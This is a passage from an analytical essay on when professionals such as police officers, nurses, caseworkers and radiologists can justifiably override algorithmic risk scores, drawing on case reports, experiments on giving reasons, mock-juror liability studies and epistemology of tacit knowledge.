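If officers did suppress their doubts, the harm would depend on how accurate those doubts were. Killings are too rare for officers to learn from experience which women are in mortal danger. Of about 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, 247 were later killed by a partner or former partner after a VioGén assessment, about 1 in 3,300. If an officer assessed 1,000 women at that average risk, there would be about a three in four chance of none of them being killed. New assaults are much more common. About 14 per cent of women at low risk report being harmed again, so an officer who kept in touch with them might learn to recognise the signs of further violence.

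The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment, and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56 per cent, as negligible or low risk. About 83 per cent of all active cases in 2024 were at those levels. A woman at a higher risk level was therefore nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though she received more protection, although this calculation is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years. It suggests that the score contained useful information, and that an officer had reason both to respect it and to watch for exceptions.

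A score can also prevail over people who never had the chance to override it. VioGén's results go to prosecutors and judges. The judge in Escarraman's case refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022, got a restraining order, but her husband ignored it. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment.

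The police's own guidance, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), presents a risk assessment as an aid to a professional's decision. But an officer's unease about a tired woman who wants to end the interview and go home doesn't reach the judge and the lawyer unless the officer writes it down or raises the score. Otherwise, they see "low risk" and have to take it more or less on trust.

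### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Hospital nurses often face a computer-generated warning alone, and hospital rules may tell them how to respond. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), the Wall Street Journal reporter Lisa Bannon describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California. An alert flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can cause the kind of blood count the alert looks for. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she feared discipline if she was mistaken. She drew blood as the protocol required, and the patient didn't have sepsis.

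Beebe's reason for disagreeing with the alert was a fact about the patient that she could state in one sentence, so she didn't need to appeal to intuition, though she had 15 years' experience. The need for permission and the prospect of blame held her back. She was also a union representative, and one well-chosen story can't show how often nurses are right about such alerts.

Sepsis alerts produce many false alarms. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model at a Michigan hospital. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88 per cent of the flagged patients, without any skill in recognising sepsis.

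Surveys by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, suggest that such disputes are fairly common. In a 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses, about a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interests. Of these, 17 per cent said they could override the algorithm, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent couldn't override it. In 2024, the union asked more than 2,300 nurses and union members about acuity scores, which estimate how much care a patient needs and can affect how many nurses a ward gets. About two-thirds of those whose employers computed such scores said the results didn't match their own assessments.

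The union campaigns against some uses of AI in hospitals, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the surveys. Nurses also have a direct interest in acuity scores, because a score that is too low can leave each nurse with more patients. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how often the software is wrong, but better evidence that many nurses feel unable to act on their disagreement.

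### Where intuition prevails and where it gives way

Intuition worked best as grounds for disputing a score in Douglas County, where colleagues with similar experience made the decision together. They formed a view before seeing the score, and the county had told them they were free to depart from the score. They could persuade one another with a few words. It worked less well where a nurse needed a doctor's permission, or where an English police officer had to justify ignoring a score to superiors who hadn't met the offender.

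These places differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. Staff may still override scores when their overrides are recorded. Hotline workers in Allegheny County closed about a third of flagged referrals, although they needed a supervisor's approval. Staff who decide as a group can still feel pressure to follow the score. One Douglas County team agreed to close a referral but worried that a supervisor outside the group would reverse the decision "because of the score".

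Intuition can also prevail when it is wrong, as the mixed outcomes of overrides by judges, probation officers and caseworkers show. A team that never has to explain itself to outsiders can protect a shared prejudice as easily as a sound judgement that is hard to put into words, because its members won't question a prejudice they all hold.

It also matters whether staff want to raise a score or lower it. VioGén let officers act on a worry by raising a score, and the social workers Snow interviewed were more willing to add concern than to drop it. A professional who acts on an unexplained worry risks a wasted visit or an unnecessary blood test, while one who acts on unexplained reassurance may later have to account for a death, with a high score already in the file.

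## Experiments on giving reasons and taking blame

Police officers and nurses who disagreed with a score said they had to explain themselves and feared blame. Experiments can measure how much these pressures change people's decisions, which interviews can't do. Researchers can ask only some participants for reasons, or change one detail of a malpractice case and keep the rest the same. But most participants have been students or members of the public, who have no long-practised skill that having to give reasons could disrupt.

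### Jams, courses and basketball

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jam with those of trained tasters. The students tasted five jams. Before rating them, about half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote down why they had chosen their degree subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ratings and the tasters' rankings was 0.55 among those who wrote about their degrees and 0.11, close to no relationship, among those who wrote about the jams.

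In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every fact about every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, note that rating everything worsened choices more than giving reasons did. If that holds for professionals, an override form with a long list of boxes could do more harm than one that requires only a reason.

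Wilson and Schooler think that searching for reasons draws people's attention to the wrong features. A student who can easily describe the chunks in a jam may start to rate jams by their chunks. Wilson and Nisbett had earlier argued that people invent plausible reasons for what they have done. The jam experiment suggests that people may then act on those reasons.

Expert opinion is a questionable standard for taste, since a student who prefers a cheap jam isn't mistaken. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) describes a follow-up that measured students' own satisfaction instead. They chose a poster to take home, and about three weeks later those who had analysed their choice were less satisfied with it. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) used an objective standard, the results of college basketball games. People who thought about their reasons predicted the winners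 less accurately than people who relied on intuition. This experiment is the closest of these to a dispute over a risk score, because it concerns a forecast that turns out right or wrong.

The jam experiment has other weaknesses. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have muddled the flavours. In an early version, people who gave reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the tasters, but only five people did this. The tasters were also practised at putting flavours into words. A nurse who has spent years describing patients to colleagues may be more like them than like the students.

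### Advertisements and rivers

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. Participants either judged how much people would like certain advertisements or estimated facts such as the length of the Amazon. Giving reasons made the judgements about advertisements worse and the factual estimates better.

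Hogarth explains the difference by comparing the errors of intuition and analysis. Intuition tends to be roughly right unless experience has taught the person something false. Analysis can be exactly right, but only if the person knows the correct method and applies it without a slip, which becomes less likely as the problem gets more complicated. Nobody has a reliable formula for an advertisement's appeal, so people who look for one will probably settle on a bad one. They can, however, work out the length of a river in steps, for instance from the width of the continent.

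Hogarth also describes an experiment in which people watched films of moving objects and could recognise which paths were unnatural. When they tried to reason out the answers instead, they made many more errors.

Analysis can produce enormous mistakes, and intuition is good at catching those. In another of Hogarth's examples, a checkout clerk tells a shopper that the groceries cost $2,376.53. The shopper expected about $100 from how full the trolley looked, and knows the total is wrong without adding up the prices. A caseworker might catch a score based on missing records in the same way. But the shopper could not have told a correct bill of $104 from an incorrect one of $97, and few disputes about scores are as easy as spotting the $2,376.53 error.

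Assessing a family involves both kinds of work. Counting ten years of referrals is like estimating the river, while sensing whether a child is afraid of her father is more like judging the advertisement. Requiring a team to give reasons could therefore improve its grasp of the history but make its impression of the child less accurate in the same meeting.

### Experiments that found no harm

Some later experiments found no harm from giving reasons. Thorsteinson and Withrow showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, one fact at a time. Some students rated the apartments immediately, while others first spent four minutes thinking, listing reasons or doing an unrelated memory task. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, but with fewer than 40 people in each, they could have missed a modest effect. They also told students that nobody would collect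 their reasons, so the students were under no pressure to persuade anyone.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested whether having to explain judgements to someone else changes how people make them or how accurate they are. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to judge how poisonous some invented bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The formula that determined the answers was so complex that people did best by comparing each bug with ones they remembered, which resembles the recognition that Simon and the Dreyfus brothers described. Everyone practised by judging the same 25 bugs ten times each, with feedback after every judgement. One group also had to explain 20 of its judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them, and could win a €50 voucher for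 good explanations.

When the participants later judged new bugs, the average error on a 50-point scale was 6.2 for people who had given explanations and 5.5 for people who hadn't. A statistical comparison favoured no effect of explaining by a factor of more than five. A second experiment, with 110 people, used a simple additive formula, for which careful reasoning should have helped but didn't.

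Explaining a judgement made people slightly less confident in it, but the quality of their explanations was almost unrelated to their accuracy by the end of practice, with correlations of −0.03 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second. A supervisor who approved only the best-explained judgements would have chosen ones hardly more accurate than the rest. Professionals may be better at explaining their work than participants who are new to a task about imaginary bugs, but the result suggests that a good explanation is not a reliable sign of a good judgement.

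These participants learned whether they had to explain their answer only after giving it, so they could not avoid the task by answering differently. A caseworker who knows from the start that dismissing a risk score of 19 means writing a paragraph can avoid writing it by agreeing with the score.

### Reasons as a filter

Goodwin (2000) tested this kind of barrier on people who could adjust statistical forecasts. The forecasts were suited to regular patterns, but special events sometimes disturbed those patterns, and people who knew about an event could allow for it. This is a milder version of Meehl's broken leg. Earlier research had found that people often changed reliable forecasts for no good reason. Goodwin tried three remedies:

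- The statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it.
- The person had to record a reason for any change.
- The person entered the size of the adjustment rather than a new forecast.

The default and the recorded reason both led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. Entering adjustments was less successful.

Companies may be making many needless changes to statistical forecasts that they could avoid. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* reports that staff at the companies it covers changed 75 per cent of statistical forecasts on average. Forecasters at a food manufacturer changed 91 per cent. A retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8 per cent, probably because they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

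Goodwin's result is compatible with the harm Wilson and Schooler found. Their students had to rate every jam, so a bad reason could only distort the rating. Goodwin's forecasters could leave the forecast alone, so having to give a reason also affected which changes they made. Requiring a reason will stop some groundless changes, but it may also stop sound ones that people can't explain.

Suppose, for illustration, that staff feel an urge to change 100 forecasts:

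- Sixty of the urges are noise, and each of these changes would add 1 point of error.
- Twenty rest on facts that staff can state, and each change would remove 4 points.
- Twenty rest on tacit knowledge, and each change would remove t points.

If staff must write down a reason, they give up 45 of the noisy changes and 15 of the tacit ones because they can't think of anything to write. They keep all the changes based on facts. The rule saves 45 points of error and loses 15t, so it improves the forecasts overall if

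45 > 15t, or t < 3.

If t is 2, the agency will see accuracy rise and may conclude that the unexplained changes were worthless, even though it has blocked three-quarters of its staff's sound tacit judgements.

Goodwin's experiment is good evidence that a filter can remove noise, but much weaker evidence about what else it removes, because someone adjusting a series of figures has little chance to notice anything like the change in a baby's colour that alarms a neonatal nurse.

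His default also improved accuracy without requiring a reason, so a little extra effort may be enough to stop idle changes. An agency could require staff to confirm each override but make giving a reason optional. This would reduce the disadvantage for people who write badly or can't explain a sound judgement.

It may also matter whether staff have to account for their results or for how they reached a decision. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise earlier research in which judging people by their results usually had bad side effects, while judging them by their methods could help, at least when the task involved weighing several facts. But people who had to justify their methods also used more irrelevant information. Courts and newspapers usually take an interest only after something has gone wrong, so the professional has a bad result to explain.

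### What mock jurors decide

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2020), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Legal scholars had predicted that following unusual advice would make doctors more liable.

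Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Providers Seen as Less Liable for Following AI Recommendations*. But a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard treatment was judged no more favourably than one who followed it. One explanation is that participants compared the doctor's decision with both normal practice and the AI's advice. Rejecting standard advice departs from both, while either response to unusual advice departs from only one.

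This matters because a professional's hunch can favor normal practice or go against it. On this evidence, a doctor who prefers the usual treatment to a strange recommendation takes no extra legal risk by following her hunch. A doctor who has an unexplained feeling that the usual treatment is wrong for this patient takes much more legal risk by acting on it if the machine also recommended that treatment. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer still advises doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong not to follow it, because that could prevent harm. This is good advice if the doctor's belief is accurate.

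Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had caught it. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, a company that sells such systems, reports that 50 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73 per cent when the AI had caught it. For lung cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 per cent. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the ten versions, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 23-point gap for the brain bleed is much clearer than the 15-point gap for cancer.

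2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which the radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a story and only the AI's part in it changed. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave no protection, since participants were equally likely to side with the radiologist when the story involved no AI.

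Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. AZmed reports that the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed the AI had caught fell from 73 to 49 per cent when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. When the AI had missed the bleed too, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

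A caseworker in Douglas County could use the same defence. Even if she can't explain why a child who scored 20 seemed safe, she can point out that about 65 of every 100 children with that score are not removed within two years. This may stop an inquiry from treating the score as a certainty she ignored, though it doesn't show that she judged well.

The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a further experiment, published in March 2026. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that it had nearly 300 mock jurors. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In another, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the result. The radiologist missed the problem in both versions. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the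 radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53 per cent after two.

The researchers didn't test why, but participants may have seen a second reading as a sign of diligence. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice would take longer but should reduce liability. In other fields, a record of the professional's first opinion might also reduce liability. Like the Mayo nurses' worry scores, the record wouldn't have to include reasons.

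### The price of disagreeing

*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, points out that liability probably influences whether doctors follow AI advice. Bernstein's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong that influence could be.

Imagine a radiologist who doubts an AI's alarm. After taking the alarm into account, she thinks there is a probability p that the patient has a bleed. She can dismiss the alarm or order another test, which costs her C in time and trouble. Suppose that a missed bleed always leads to a lawsuit, that losing it would cost her L, and that her chance of losing is J, the share of mock jurors who would hold her liable. If she considers only her own interests, she will dismiss the alarm when

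p × J × L < C.

Suppose C is 3 per cent of L. If J is 50 per cent, as it was when the AI had raised no alarm, she will skip the test when p is below 6 per cent. If J is 73 per cent, she will skip it only when p is below about 4 per cent. When p is between 4 and 6 per cent, she orders the test only because someone could later hold the alarm against her. This pressure doesn't depend on how accurate her estimates of p are, so it restrains skilled radiologists as much as careless ones.

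More caution may be good for patients, but it works in only one direction. The table shows what a professional can expect after following or rejecting a score. The experiments by Bernstein and colleagues support only the two entries about missed harm, and the others are inferences.

| Decision | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it, and the score is right | Finds or prevents harm, and nobody complains | Nothing happens, and nobody asks |
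| Follows it, and the score is wrong | Makes a needless visit or orders a needless test | Misses the harm and gets about as much blame as if there had been no score |
| Rejects it, and the professional is right | Saves effort, but can't easily prove that this took skill | Finds harm, or prevents it and appears to have overreacted |
| Rejects it, and the professional is wrong | Misses the harm with a warning on file, and gets the most blame | Makes a needless visit or orders a needless test, and may have to explain why |

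A professional may lose a career by wrongly rejecting a high score but gains little by rightly rejecting one. Professionals could therefore follow almost every high score while privately believing that many are wrong, which fits the chief inspector's fear that someone would one day ask why he had done nothing.

Mock jurors are better stand-ins for real jurors than students are for nurses, because juries consist of ordinary members of the public. But the mock jurors read a short account, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, then argue with one another. Researchers who repeated Tobia's experiment in a civil-law country also included physicians, who showed the same pattern but were much more lenient. This gives some reason to expect a similar pattern when colleagues review a case inside a hospital. Child-protection staff and police officers more often answer to supervisors, official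 inquiries and the press, whose reactions these experiments didn't measure.

### Whether people must explain more than machines do

Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that audiences do not demand more explanation from people than from machines, so a professional with an unexplained doubt may not be at a disadvantage before anything goes wrong. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes how the researchers asked people to imagine either an expert or an algorithm judging whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed disease or whom to hire from a video interview. In all three cases, people thought they understood how the expert decided better than how the algorithm did.

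Much of this understanding was an illusion. When people first had to explain how the decision would be made, they rated their own understanding lower for both the expert and the algorithm. The ratings fell further for the expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume experts decide much as they would themselves, and two further experiments support this. Participants who heard that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk felt they understood the expert better, but not the algorithm. Those who thought about how they differed from a radiologist felt they understood the radiologist less well, but those who did the same exercise for an algorithm did not feel they understood it less.

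A caseworker who says "this family seems fine to me" may therefore get the benefit of the doubt, because her listeners think they know how she reached that view. This advantage is probably greatest among colleagues who see themselves as similar to her, as in Douglas County's team meetings. It could disappear in an inquiry that examines the decision step by step. She might also weaken it by telling a court that her training lets her notice what others can't, since that emphasizes how she differs from the people she needs to convince.

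These results are consistent with the liability experiments. Bonezzi's participants considered the expert and the algorithm separately, without learning who was right. Bernstein's participants knew that the AI had caught the bleed and the radiologist had missed it, which they could see without understanding how either worked. Professionals in the liability experiments therefore seem to be at a disadvantage because of a bad outcome and a recorded warning, not because people are generally expected to explain themselves better than machines.

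Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people could harm society. Young objects that the algorithm's greater accuracy has to be shown in each field. She adds that people may trust a judge without an explanation because becoming a judge is hard, and that an algorithm could earn the same trust through a good record.

The balance may shift again when the AI's predictions come with explanations. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people think aloud as they used an AI's predictions in two tasks. Some explanations listed the features that had influenced the prediction, and others showed similar examples. Participants drew on intuitions about the likely outcome, which features mattered and where the AI might fail.

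The lists of features didn't improve people's decisions and made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. The examples did improve decisions, and people who saw them did better than the AI alone. A plausible reason is that a list of features provides an argument for the prediction, which someone with only an intuition finds hard to answer. Similar examples let people use their own ability to recognise cases. If a child-protection agency showed its staff a few past families that the model treats as similar to the present one, a caseworker who couldn't explain her doubt in general terms might still be able to point to the family that doesn't belong with the others.

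## Philosophical and legal arguments about unexplained judgements

A caseworker who can't explain her doubt about a score may still have good grounds for it. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), the philosopher William Alston distinguishes being justified in a belief, which is a condition a person is in, from justifying it, which is something a person does, usually by giving an argument. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has never tried to prove it to anyone. The same is true of most of what people know through their senses.

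An agency that asks a worker for written reasons learns whether she can justify her doubt, but may easily take her answer as showing whether she is justified in having it. Alston complained that philosophers constantly confuse the two as well. He later suggested that they are so close because the concept of a justified belief comes from people's habit of challenging one another's beliefs and answering the challenges.

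Alston also distinguishes several ways of meeting an obligation, with the example of a host who ought to make a guest feel welcome. The host may succeed, perhaps by luck. He may do what he has good reason to think will work, even if it fails. He may also do the right thing merely to amuse himself. A belief can be sound or unsound in similar ways. A person may have adequate evidence, have good reason to think the evidence adequate, and hold the belief because of it, but one of these can be true without the others.

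Suppose one worker hears fear in a child's voice and distrusts a low risk score without knowing why. Her doubt rests on real evidence, but she has no good reason to think the evidence adequate, because she can't identify it. A colleague dislikes a high score, searches the file for an objection and finds that the child eats at school every day. He can see that this fact is relevant, but he doubted the score before he found it. A supervisor who insists on reasons will approve his override and stop hers. Alston thinks people avoid blame for a belief if they have good reason to think their evidence adequate. By that standard, the first worker could be right and still be open to criticism.

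He doubts that people can choose what to believe. Someone who sees a car coming down the street can't decide to believe it isn't there. If he is right, an agency can't sensibly order its staff to stop doubting a score, and can only regulate what they do about their doubts.

### Chicken-sexers and a clairvoyant

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe or defend that process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to an early account of knowledge as true belief that is certain and comes from a reliable process. That account attracted little interest until the 1960s. Internalists hold that justification depends only on things within the believer's own perspective, which many of them take to mean things the believer could discover by reflection. On that view, a worker who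 can find no grounds for her doubt is not justified, however often such doubts prove correct.

Philosophers often discuss chicken-sexers, who reliably separate male from female chicks, supposedly without any idea how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains that some philosophers have concluded from this example that knowledge doesn't require justification. A chicken-sexer might know that a chick is male without being justified in believing it.

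Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, used the advice of an expert who had sorted chicks for decades to write short instructions about which shapes to look for. After people who had never done the job read the instructions, their accuracy on a set of photographs rose from about 60 to 84 per cent. So chicken-sexing, which philosophers often cite as knowledge that nobody can explain, is largely what Harry Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which could be explained but usually isn't.

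Laurence BonJour, an internalist, invented a case to show that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. His power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour expects readers to agree that Norman's belief isn't justified, because Norman can't tell where it came from.

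Amia Srinivasan answers with the case of Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a friend's home. The friend's father is generous and polite, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She goes over the evening and can't find anything he did that would justify this belief. He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

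Reliabilists can also accept that Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, is unjustified by adding a condition, such as requiring the belief to come from an intellectual ability that is properly part of the believer's character. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's arguments themselves depend on a highly questionable idea of what rational and responsible belief requires.

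The two cases probably prompt different reactions because readers have good reason to think people can sense hostility, but none to think anyone is clairvoyant. Nour has also spent years finding out whether her impressions of people were right. A ward nurse who soon learns what happens to her patients resembles Nour. A hotline worker who rarely hears what became of a family is closer to Norman, although readers are told that Norman's power is real and have no such assurance about the hotline worker's intuition.

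Internalists disagree about what counts as internal. Some include only what a person can reach by reflection, so cues she can't identify don't help justify her judgement. Others include everything in her mental life, even what she has registered unconsciously. On that view, the cues might justify her judgement, and an internalist could side with Nour.

Reliabilists face what philosophers call the generality problem. A single judgement can be classed under many processes. A caseworker's doubt is an intuition, an intuition about neglect, and an intuition about neglect at the end of a long shift. Each may have a different success rate, and reliabilism doesn't settle which one counts. Anyone measuring a caseworker's reliability also has to choose which process to measure.

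### What a listener can reasonably believe

A supervisor hears only that the worker is worried. Even if her worry is sound, he may reasonably give it little weight, because he doesn't know whether her worries are usually worth heeding.

Suppose a child's risk of harm is 5 per cent and half of the agency's workers are skilled at sensing danger. Skilled workers worry about 60 per cent of the children who will come to harm and 6 per cent of the others. Unskilled workers worry about 20 per cent of each group. If a worker is worried about the child and the supervisor knows she is skilled, he should put the risk at 34 per cent. If he can't tell whether she is skilled, he should put it at about 14 per cent. The second figure is so much lower partly because unskilled workers worry more than twice as often, so they raise about 70 per cent of the worries he hears.

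Without a record of past judgements, the worker should arrive at much the same 14 per cent as her supervisor. Her only evidence that she is skilled is her own confidence, and Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence is a poor guide.

A record of how the worker's past judgements turned out would largely remove the practical disagreement between reliabilists and internalists. If she can say that harm followed in 12 of the last 35 cases that worried her, she has a reason she can reach by reflection and state to others. That reason concerns her judgement rather than the child, but it still supports her belief about the child. Norman would likewise be in a much better position if he had written down his visions and checked them against the newspapers.

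People act on unexplained advice from experts whose records they have never seen, relying instead on substitutes such as qualifications, seniority and a good reputation among colleagues. These are better than nothing, but the studies of overrides and gut feelings found that length of experience, at least, was an unreliable guide to who judged well.

### Why the score tends to win the argument

A person who doubts a risk score but cannot state her reasons is at a disadvantage in an argument, because the score looks precise and documented. Several things contribute to this disadvantage, but only some of them are relevant to which judgement is more likely to be true.

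Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that people find judgements of quality hard to make and are tempted to replace them with whatever they can count. They quote the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who warned in 1971 that "readily quantifiable variables" could dwarf those that are harder to measure. In a meeting, a risk score of "19 out of 20" sounds more exact than a professional's "I think he'll be all right", but a score near the top of the Douglas County scale leaves a great deal of uncertainty about any one child.

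An agency can reduce this difference by asking the worker for a number too. If she puts the chance of removal at 10 per cent, her colleagues can at least compare that directly with the score. Her number may be badly calibrated, and writing it down doesn't make it better evidence. But it shows how far she disagrees with the score, unlike a remark such as "he'll be all right".

Whoever departs from the default also usually bears the burden of proof, as supervisors in Allegheny County did when they wanted to close certain high-scoring referrals. Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel (2022), in "I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That, Doctor", warn that diagnostic software can likewise shift the burden onto doctors, even if nobody intended it.

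Requiring staff to give reasons for departing from a score is reasonable when the score is right in most of the disagreements. If staff and the score are each right half the time, following the score in every unresolved case would be no more accurate than tossing a coin, and staff who can't explain their judgement would always be overruled. An agency therefore needs to know how often the score is right when staff disagree with it before deciding who must give reasons. It can't work this out from the score's accuracy across all cases.

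An unexplained judgement also gives an opponent nothing to test. If a caseworker says only that something about a mother reassures her, a colleague can accept or reject this but can't look for the mistake, and the caseworker can't find it herself. She would usually think again if she learned that a reason she had stated was false, but without a stated reason she may never come across the fact that should have changed her mind. This part of her disadvantage is deserved, because judgements that others can correct are more likely to end up right.

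The score is easier to check, at least in principle, since staff can look for wrong dates of birth or missing records. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) argues that systems for professionals should be "contestable", meaning that users can question and challenge a prediction while working with it. Transparency alone doesn't achieve this, because a professional may see every weight in a model and still have no way to act on an objection. Contestability would also help professionals who can't explain their judgement if it let them, for instance, change one input and see whether the score moved towards their own view.

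Finally, the worker usually has no recorded success rate to compare with the score's published accuracy figures, only her memories of past cases. Even a short record can be informative if she is very skilled. Suppose she closes 20 referrals on children with a 35 per cent risk of removal. If she has no skill, about 7 of the children will later be removed, and the chance of 2 or fewer removals is about 1 in 80. (This ignores the fact that closing a referral may itself prevent a removal.) But an agency with 80 unskilled workers should expect one of them to do this well by luck, so it would need to see her repeat the result.

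Keeping records therefore deals with the most serious part of the disadvantage, while asking for numbers deals with the most superficial part. Neither helps an opponent find the flaw in a particular judgement, which requires someone else to look at the case.

### Whether there is a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of algorithms ask too much because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges and loan officers can give reasons, but those reasons don't reveal the brain processes that led to the decision. Hunches and first impressions strongly influence decisions, and people often invent explanations afterwards. They conclude that since nobody expects judges to reveal their brain processes, nobody should insist on seeing the inner workings of an algorithm if it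 can offer the kind of explanation people give.

Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from Daniel Dennett to describe the ordinary kind of explanation. One can explain a chess computer's move through its circuits, through its program, or by saying that it "wanted" to protect its king. People explain one another in the last way, through beliefs and desires, as when we say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she wanted to save money for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at this level are enough for practical purposes, and that algorithms can often provide something similar, such as a list of the factors that counted most. They favour a legal right to an explanation, but they worry that regulators who demand more than this will keep accurate systems out of medicine and the courts, where those systems could do the most good.

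Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply with the example of the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of a Boeing 737 Max, and software pushed the plane's nose down. To explain the crash, an investigator needs to know that the designers had let the system depend on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high doesn't explain it. A program is usually much easier to examine and change than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms do, and may demand more of algorithms.

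They also doubt that every algorithm has "beliefs" that anyone could state. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated combination of the brightness of four pixels. If no word corresponds to that combination, beliefs can't explain the network's output, even when the system is working perfectly.

Their reply is convincing when software malfunctions. When Allegheny County's software turned family histories into zeros, saying that the tool "thought" these families had no past referrals would have been a true but useless explanation of the low scores. To find the fault, someone had to check how the data reached the model.

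Another reply accepts that people and AI are both opaque. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument of Zerilli's group in steps and denies that concern about opaque AI is mistaken just because people are no more transparent. People may reasonably worry that machines are opaque in a different way. A colleague's hidden reasoning is probably rather like one's own, which makes its errors easier to guess. A model may fail on cases that no person would find difficult. However, in the experiments by Andrea Bonezzi's team, people understood experts less well than they supposed, which is a reason not to trust such guesses too much.

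Three experiments in Bonezzi (2022) found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Office procedure often does the reverse, requiring staff to explain why they rejected a score but not why they followed it.

### When a doctor and a machine disagree

Two doctors who reach different diagnoses can explain their reasoning to each other, and one may learn that the other noticed a rash or overlooked a drug. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque algorithm can't do this. She may know that the algorithm is very accurate on average, but not whether it has taken account of what troubles her about this patient, so she can't tell whether the disagreement is a reason to change her mind. Grote and Berens fear that this uncertainty will weaken doctors'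 authority, and that some doctors will defer to the algorithm to protect themselves.

If a doctor's judgement is tacit and the risk score she disputes is also unexplained, she has no stated reasons to compare. Some philosophers think a person who disagrees with an equally reliable judge should give both opinions equal weight. If the score is as reliable as the doctor, this would leave her undecided, but she still has to treat the patient.

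Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel look for the conditions under which a doctor's disagreement with software is "meaningful", so that the doctor can remain responsible for the outcome without having to prove the software wrong. Kempt and Nagel have also proposed that doctors should seek a second doctor's opinion when the software's diagnosis differs from their own.

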